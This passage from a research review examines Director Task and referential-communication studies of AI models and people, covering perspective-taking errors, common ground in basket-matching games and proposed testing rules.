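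A more basic objection is that a cooperative follower, knowing which blocks the director can see, should understand the request from the director's side without being told to. If a human assistant correctly worked out what the director could see and then handed over the hidden block, we would hardly blame the earlier question. Grok and Astra read the same prompt and almost never made the mistake, so the wording didn't make it unavoidable.

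OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, supports this objection in spirit. Under it, models should respect both the "explicit wording and underlying intent" of instructions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. But the director is not the model's user in any of the prompts. The director is a figure in a picture, and the experimenter's prompt quotes the director's words. Under the *Model Spec*, quoted text has no authority of its own. The experimenter's question, "Which number will you move?", is literally a request for a prediction, and the model never had to move anything.

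Guo and colleagues' explanation is most convincing for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models chose the hidden block in 2% of replies without the visibility question, and in 1% or 2% with it when the request mentioned what the director wanted. The explanation is least convincing for GPT-6 Luna, which chose the hidden block in 37% of replies without the visibility question, and in 63% when asked what the director wanted. That model seems to have real trouble using the director's view.

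Terra is somewhere in between. Its 91% accuracy without the question shows that it can choose correctly, so its errors with the question don't mean it lacks the ability. But someone who wants a particular block can't depend on a model that goes from almost always right to almost always wrong because of one extra question, even if the cause is a misunderstanding.

### Why did August and October differ?

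The two studies used similar scenes but differed in many other ways.

| | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Letters and colours, with answers in colour words | Digits, with answers in numbers |
| Scenes | 12, with three runs each | 160, with five runs each |
| Request | Largest or smallest block | Largest block |
| Prompts | Separate prompts for the report, the choice and both together | Pairs of prompts that differ in one part |
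| Reasoning before the answer | None | Medium effort |
| Models | Nine, two of them from OpenAI | Ten, seven of them from OpenAI |
| Effect of the visibility question | Average share of correct choices rose from 12.0% to 59.3% | Hidden-block choices rose on seven of nine models |

GPT-5.5 is the only model in both studies. In August, the visibility question raised its correct choices from 0 to 10 out of 12 (83%). In October, the question lowered them from 92.9% to 79.9%. GPT-5.5 therefore did about equally well in both studies with the question, but much better in October without it. Its score without the question left room mainly for improvement in August and mainly for decline in October.

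Nobody yet knows what caused the opposite effects. Guo and colleagues suggest the labels, the scenes and the wording of the prompts as possible causes, but their data can't distinguish between them. Reasoning may also explain the difference. In October, Qwen worked out which blocks the director could see in 751 of 800 reasoning texts, even when the prompt didn't include the visibility question. A model that already does this gains little from the question, which may only make it do worse by changing how it interprets the request. In August, the models wrote no reasoning, so they may have considered the director's view only because of the question. Running the same scenes with reasoning switched on and off would test this guess.

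Research with written stories supports the August result. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, showed the small model Llama-3.1-8B its own answer about what a character knew before asking what the character would do. Its accuracy on the second question rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. Both questions are about the same character, so the model has no reason to switch to its own point of view. But in August, the visibility question also helped with the move request, which was about the model's own action. Guo and colleagues' explanation is therefore incomplete.

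The October study appears to be the latest run of the Director Task on AI models. The closest work since then is *SpatialToM* (2026), a November benchmark with 14 tasks on what another agent can see, know or do. In one, the model must pick out the object hidden from the other agent. This is close to a visibility question, but it doesn't test how a model handles an ambiguous request.

### How to run the task on an AI model

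The results from August and October suggest several rules for future tests.

1. **Ask for the choice on its own, then again with the visibility question.** The two prompts should be otherwise identical and run in the same batch. The choice on its own is the better main score, because people who want something passed to them don't usually begin by asking what they can see.

2. **Use more than one wording of the request.** At least one version should ask what the director means and another what the model will do. It would be better still to make the director the model's user and have the model carry out the request, for example by controlling a simulated arm.

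3. **Choose labels that can't be confused with the request.** Digits are a bad choice when the request is for the "largest" block. Colour words caused a smaller problem in August, when models tended to call a blue block cyan in two scenes. In the control trials, Zhang and colleagues therefore accepted the right letter even if the colour name was wrong. Plain letters avoid both problems.

4. **Vary which block is hidden.** In October's main scenes, a model that always took the second-largest block would have been right every time. Guo and colleagues did make 160 further scenes that hide the largest, middle or smallest of three blocks, but used them only to check the visibility reports. Scenes in which the director can see everything are also necessary.

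5. **Include a rule without a director.** None of the 2026 studies of vision-language models included a control like the grey-slot rule.

6. **Test with and without an explanation of what the director knows.** If a model succeeds only with the explanation, it can follow the rule but doesn't work it out reliably. The two scores should stay separate.

7. **Report every kind of answer.** This means correct choices, hidden-block choices, other errors, and how often a correct report accompanies a hidden-block choice. Saxena and colleagues likewise recommend separate scores for recognising what someone believes and for using it. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B's overall score of 51.5% concealed 99.4% on the first and less than 30% on the second.

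8. **Check which question the model answered.** Reading its reasoning can help, where the developer makes that available. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), by an overlapping group of researchers, makes a similar recommendation for tests that score only the probability of fixed answer options. It advises looking at what the model would write if it could continue freely, since it may be answering something other than what the tester meant to ask.

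9. **Give people the same prompts.** Guo and colleagues tested only models, and whether the visibility question would also change which block a person picks is an open question. Until someone tries it, we can't say whether the models' sensitivity to it is unusual.

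## 2023–2026: Speaking to a partner with a different view and tracking what is shared

People who work with an AI system also need it to describe things to them. The reversed Director Task, in which the tested party speaks, measures this skill. The typical mistake is leakage, in which a speaker's words reveal something that only the speaker can see.

### The small triangle

*Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!* (Wardlow Lane and colleagues, 2006) tested human speakers. In its example, both partners can see a triangle, but only the speaker can see a second, larger one. The speaker has to describe the shared triangle.

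| | Speaker | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles in view | a small one and a large one | the small one |
| Shortest description that singles out the target | "the small triangle" | "the triangle" |

A speaker who says "the small triangle" still leads the listener to the right figure but, as with "the small square" earlier, also lets her guess that there is a larger one. On control trials the hidden figure has a different shape but the same size, for example a small square, so "small" doesn't help either partner tell the figures apart.

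Half the time, the experimenters told speakers to conceal what the hidden figure was. Speakers referred to it more often with this instruction than without it. This result doesn't fit well with Hawkins and colleagues' explanation for followers' mistakes, that checking the other person's view often isn't worth the effort, because these speakers had a reason to be careful and did worse. Damen and colleagues suggest that wanting to keep a figure secret makes it more prominent in the speaker's mind.

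### A visibility question for human speakers

Damen and colleagues also used a task similar to the visibility question that researchers ask AI models. Before each description, one group of speakers had to select the three figures their listener could see. A second group selected the four figures they themselves could see, and a third answered no question. The table shows how often speakers used a size or colour word that distinguished the target from the hidden figure.

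| Question before each description | Experiment 1 (90 pairs) | Experiment 2 (103 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 32% |
| Which figures does your listener see? | 45% | 28% |
| Which figures do you see? | 29% | 39% |

Neither question made a statistically reliable difference. In the second experiment the experimenter checked each answer, so speakers knew what the listener could see. They still used these words almost as often as speakers who answered no question.

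The percentages probably overstate leakage, though. In the first experiment, speakers used such words 43% of the time when the hidden figure had the same shape as the target, and still used them 40% of the time when the shapes differed and naming the shape would have been enough. About two thirds of these speakers either mentioned size and colour on every trial or used no adjectives at all, so many of them were probably following a habit. Such habits also make the groups hard to compare. In a group of 30, three more speakers who always describe figures in full would raise the average by ten points.

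*Taking common ground into account*, a brain-imaging study, found that speakers generally adapted to what their listener could see, but not on every trial, so human performance is an inconsistent standard for judging AI speakers.

### AI speakers

Tang, Mao and Suhr tested vision-language models as both speakers and listeners in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024). The two partners see the same three-dimensional scene from different places, so a description that works for the speaker may fail for the listener. Zeng, Li and colleagues report in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) that the 2024 study used nearly 3,000 descriptions written by people, and that the models did worse than people in both roles. Training an open model on evidence of whether communication had succeeded improved its results, but pairs of people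 still did better.

Success or failure gives a speaker only one piece of feedback for a whole description. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, tried to give feedback on individual words. They trained a model on nearly 17,000 recordings of where people looked in a picture while listening to a description. For each word, the model predicts where a listener would look next. They then had Molmo-7B, a small open vision-language model, describe objects to this simulated listener and rewarded it according to the predicted gaze.

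Finally, people heard the descriptions and clicked on the object they thought each one meant. These are the results for some of the speakers:

| Speaker | Listeners found the object | Words per description | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before this training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 s |
| Rewarded if the gaze reached the object at any point | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 s |
| Rewarded for each word that brought the gaze closer | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 s |
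| Rewarded only for final success, without gaze | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 s |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 s |

The paper's abstract reports that descriptions shrank from 15.4 to 4.0 words and success rose from 75.2% to 80.0%, but no single speaker achieved both. The speaker that used four words was hardly more successful than before training. It had learned to convey as much in far fewer words, often by giving a location. For one image, the untrained model described a white bowl, its border, the sauce inside and its place in the picture, while this speaker output only "Bottom-left". In a sample of 50 descriptions, training on gaze removed many unnecessary words but also made more of the descriptions ambiguous.

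The speaker and listener in Wright and Suhr's study looked at the same picture, so the study doesn't test whether a speaker allows for a different view, with one accidental exception. Wright and Suhr drew a red box around an object to show the speaker which one to describe, and one of the speakers trained without gaze told its listener that a bowl was "highlighted by a red box". The listener presumably couldn't see the box, since it would have given away the answer, so mentioning it didn't help the listener find the bowl.

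Wright and Suhr did not try the method on the reversed task, but it might suit it well. If the simulated listener couldn't see the larger triangle, the word "small" wouldn't bring its gaze closer to the target, and a speaker rewarded word by word would get no reward for saying it.

### Common ground that grows through talk

Clark and Marshall counted earlier talk, as well as what both partners can see, as a basis for mutual knowledge. For many objects, earlier talk matters more. Two people looking at the same oddly shaped basket may have no obvious name for it. In a process called grounding, one suggests a description, and the other accepts it, asks about it or offers a better one. Once they have agreed on a description, they can shorten it and use it again.

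In a study by Zeng and colleagues, a director sees pictures of 12 baskets in a certain order and describes them to a follower in a text chat. The follower has the same 12 pictures plus four others, and has to pick out the 12 and put them in the director's order. Each pair plays four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time. By the third round, one human pair was calling a basket the "scary rodent". Another pair referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which nobody else would understand.

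The AI player was GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, with its reasoning switched off so it would answer quickly. It received everything both partners had written. The last column shows the average change in accuracy from one round to the next.

| Director and follower | Pairs | Correct in round 1 | Change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | about 80% | +4.0 points |
| AI and AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
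| AI director, human follower | 17 | about 85% | −15.3 points |
| Human director, AI follower | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not reliable) |

Human pairs ended above 90% and used about 75 fewer words in each new round. Pairs of models began with about three times as many words as human pairs and didn't use fewer in later rounds. The AI followers often repeated a whole description back where a person would write "got it".

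The decline was worst when a model directed a person. A steady fall of 15 points per round would take these pairs from 85% to about 40% by the fourth round. Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline to the AI director, which sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round and kept adding new words to descriptions instead of settling on a shared one. Some human followers tried asking questions, then gave up.

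Part of the decline reflects the director losing track of the order, since a follower who understands a description perfectly still puts the basket in the wrong place if the director describes it too early. The changing descriptions are better evidence about common ground, because a director who remembers that "the tall one with two loops" worked last time has no reason to describe that basket in a new way.

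Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground" is too strong. In follow-up runs with reasoning switched on, pairs of GPT-5.2 models got 92% to 100% of the baskets right in the last round. They count these runs as further evidence against common ground because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but a pair that starts with 11 or 12 of 12 baskets right has almost no room to improve. There were at most two runs of each kind, so they can't establish that reasoning solves the problem either. Better evidence for the paper's conclusion is that the descriptions stayed long in these runs too.

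A study by Jones and colleagues, which Zeng and colleagues cite, also points to a narrower conclusion, that models may be able to settle on shared descriptions with each other but still fail to do so with people. Over 50 rounds of describing abstract figures, pairs of models became more accurate and more consistent in their wording, as human pairs did, but mixed pairs of a person and a model did poorly. The partners learned after each choice whether it was right, which may have helped.

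### Overhearing is harder than taking part

Many tests of language models give them a finished conversation to read, which makes them overhearers who can't ask what "the tall one" means or show that they have understood. In an older experiment by Schober and Clark, players in a matching game made almost no mistakes, while overhearers who heard every word got about 80% right in the first round and 90% in the fourth.

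Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, gave seven models transcripts of a similar game with pictures of baskets and dogs. The human players had matched every picture correctly. The best average for any model in any round was 76.5%, and no model improved consistently as it read more rounds by the same pair. People who overhear such a game are somewhat less accurate than the players, but they still learn the pair's private vocabulary. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but newer ones can be checked for the same learning.

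A model could also err by assuming too much agreement. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, tested this with recorded dialogues in which one person, the giver, describes a route on a map and the other, the follower, draws it. Their maps differ slightly, and neither can see the other's. In one example, the giver's map has two parked vans and the follower's has only the lower one. When the giver mentions "the parked van", meaning the upper one, the follower takes it to be the lower one. Both may believe they have understood each other.

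The dataset covers 13,077 expressions in 128 dialogues and records what each person took each expression to mean. The two interpretations matched in 72.1% of cases. In most of the others, the listener hadn't yet settled on an interpretation, and in 239 cases the two people had different landmarks in mind. The models read the dialogue and answered yes or no when asked whether the interpretations matched. Li and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, most closely.

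| Given with the dialogue | Answered "yes" | Correct when interpretations matched | Correct when they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5% | 59.0% | 67.7% |
| Both maps | 72.7% | 82.2% | 51.8% |
| Giver's map only | 79.1% | 87.9% | 43.6% |
| Follower's map only | 79.4% | 87.2% | 40.8% |
| Two blank images | 18.4% | 22.0% | 91.0% |

The model recognised agreement more often with the maps, but it also missed more cases where there was no agreement. Written descriptions of the maps had much the same effect, while blank images had the opposite effect. The result therefore depends on what the model learns about the landmarks, and little on whether that information comes from a picture or from text. Li and colleagues argue that the model treats a landmark both people could be talking about as one they have already agreed on.

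The evidence for overestimation is mixed when the model has both maps. It answered "yes" in 72.7% of cases, almost exactly the true rate of 72.1%, and the average of the last two columns rose from 63% to 67%, so the maps helped it tell the cases apart. Still, it was right in 73.7% of all cases, only 1.6 points more than if it had always answered "yes".

The results were clearer when the model had only one map. It answered "yes" too often overall, and with only the follower's map it caught 26% of the 239 misunderstandings, compared with 47% when it had no map. This setup is also more relevant to an AI partner, which usually has its own view of a scene and no direct access to the other person's.

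Not all small models show this pattern. Maps made Qwen3-VL-4B answer "yes" *less* often, and Gemma-3-12B seldom answered "yes" with or without them. None of the five models could reason before answering, and the largest had 12 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading models.

The distinction matters for the Director Task because, in a standard trial, every object both partners can see counts as common ground. That works for the candles, since both players know the word and can see which slots are open. But a model that equated shared sight with shared understanding would pass every candle trial and still miss the confusion about the van.

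### What people expect from a computer partner

People also adjust how much they take a partner's perspective depending on who the partner is. *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication* (Loy and Demberg, 2023) again tests the follower, here a person taking instructions from a supposed computer. A recorded voice says, for example, "Give me the stapler on the right" when two identical staplers are on a table. If the partner's figure sits on the opposite side, the follower can give the stapler on their own right or the one on the partner's right.

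Both readings are reasonable, so taking "right" to mean one's own right is not an error, unlike an egocentric choice in the Director Task. Loy and Demberg call people egocentric if they used their own perspective on more than 70% of such trials.

| Experiment | Partner | Egocentric followers |
|---|---|---|
| 1: left and right | supposed human | 108 of 134 (81%) |
| | computer | 125 of 140 (89%) |
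| 2: front and back | supposed human | 8 of 99 (8%) |
| | computer | 38 of 121 (31%) |
| 3: both kinds | basic computer | 53 of 138 (38%) |
| | modern computer | 88 of 146 (60%) |

(For the last figure, the paper prints 56%, apparently because it divides by the 156 people originally assigned to that group.)

People took the computer's perspective less often than a human's, and a modern computer's less often than a basic one's. In 2011, Duran and colleagues had found that people took a computer's perspective more often than a human's. Loy and Demberg suggest that people now expect more of computers and so leave the computer to do the adapting. Human speakers and listeners divide the work in a similar way, with one doing less when the other seems able to do more.

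The third experiment supports this explanation best because everyone in it had a computer partner. But the basic and modern computers differed in both appearance and voice, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. The comparison with 2011 is weaker evidence because the two studies also differed in trials and instructions. Loy and Demberg collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and predicted that the tendency would grow.

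If they are right, an AI system that seems capable gets less help from its human partner. Someone who assumes that a robot has accounted for their position will take "on the right" to mean their own right. If the robot meant its own right, it would mislead the people who trust it most.

### What a single trial leaves out

A standard Director Task trial tests one important part of working together, which is interpreting a request in light of what the other person can see at that moment. The trial ends when the follower makes a choice, so it can't show whether the partners would notice and repair a mistake. Patania and colleagues let followers ask questions in their text-based household, but the 2026 tests of vision-language models scored only the models' answers.

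The follower also has little to remember. In the 2003 version with the bag, people had to recall a hidden object, but no version of the candle trial requires them to recall how the partners described something ten minutes earlier. The AI directors in the basket game went wrong on that kind of recall.

In most versions of the task, the director stays in one place and sees the same things throughout a trial. A person in a kitchen walks around, opens cupboards and puts things away, so what they can see and what they know change separately. Rubio-Fernández's experiment with the shifted grey cell is a rare case where followers had to notice such a change for themselves.

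A scripted or drawn director also does not adapt to its partner. Hawkins and colleagues found that followers picked the hidden object much less often when directors could choose their own words, and Loy and Demberg's results suggest that people will also adjust to what they think a machine can do. A model might therefore do better with a real person than its score suggests if that person adds helpful detail, or worse if the person expects the model to do all the adapting.

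Whether Director Task scores predict success in joint work is still unknown. Prunty, Zhang and Guo and their colleagues did not have their models carry out a longer task with a partner, and Zeng and colleagues did not give theirs the Director Task. Gemini 3 Pro, which appears in both kinds of study, chose the right block in all 12 of Zhang and colleagues' scenes. But when it played Zeng and colleagues' basket game with GPT-5.2, accuracy fell to 50% by the fourth round, whichever model was the director. This is only weak evidence that a perfect score doesn't guarantee good teamwork, because each of these pairings was run at most twice and GPT-5.2 may have caused the decline.

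A proper test would give the same models both the Director Task and a longer job with human partners, then check whether the models that choose fewer hidden objects also work better with people. It would also need a measure of general ability, because stronger models will probably do better at both. If Director Task scores predicted teamwork no better than, say, scores on a picture-reading test, we would learn little from them about collaboration in particular.
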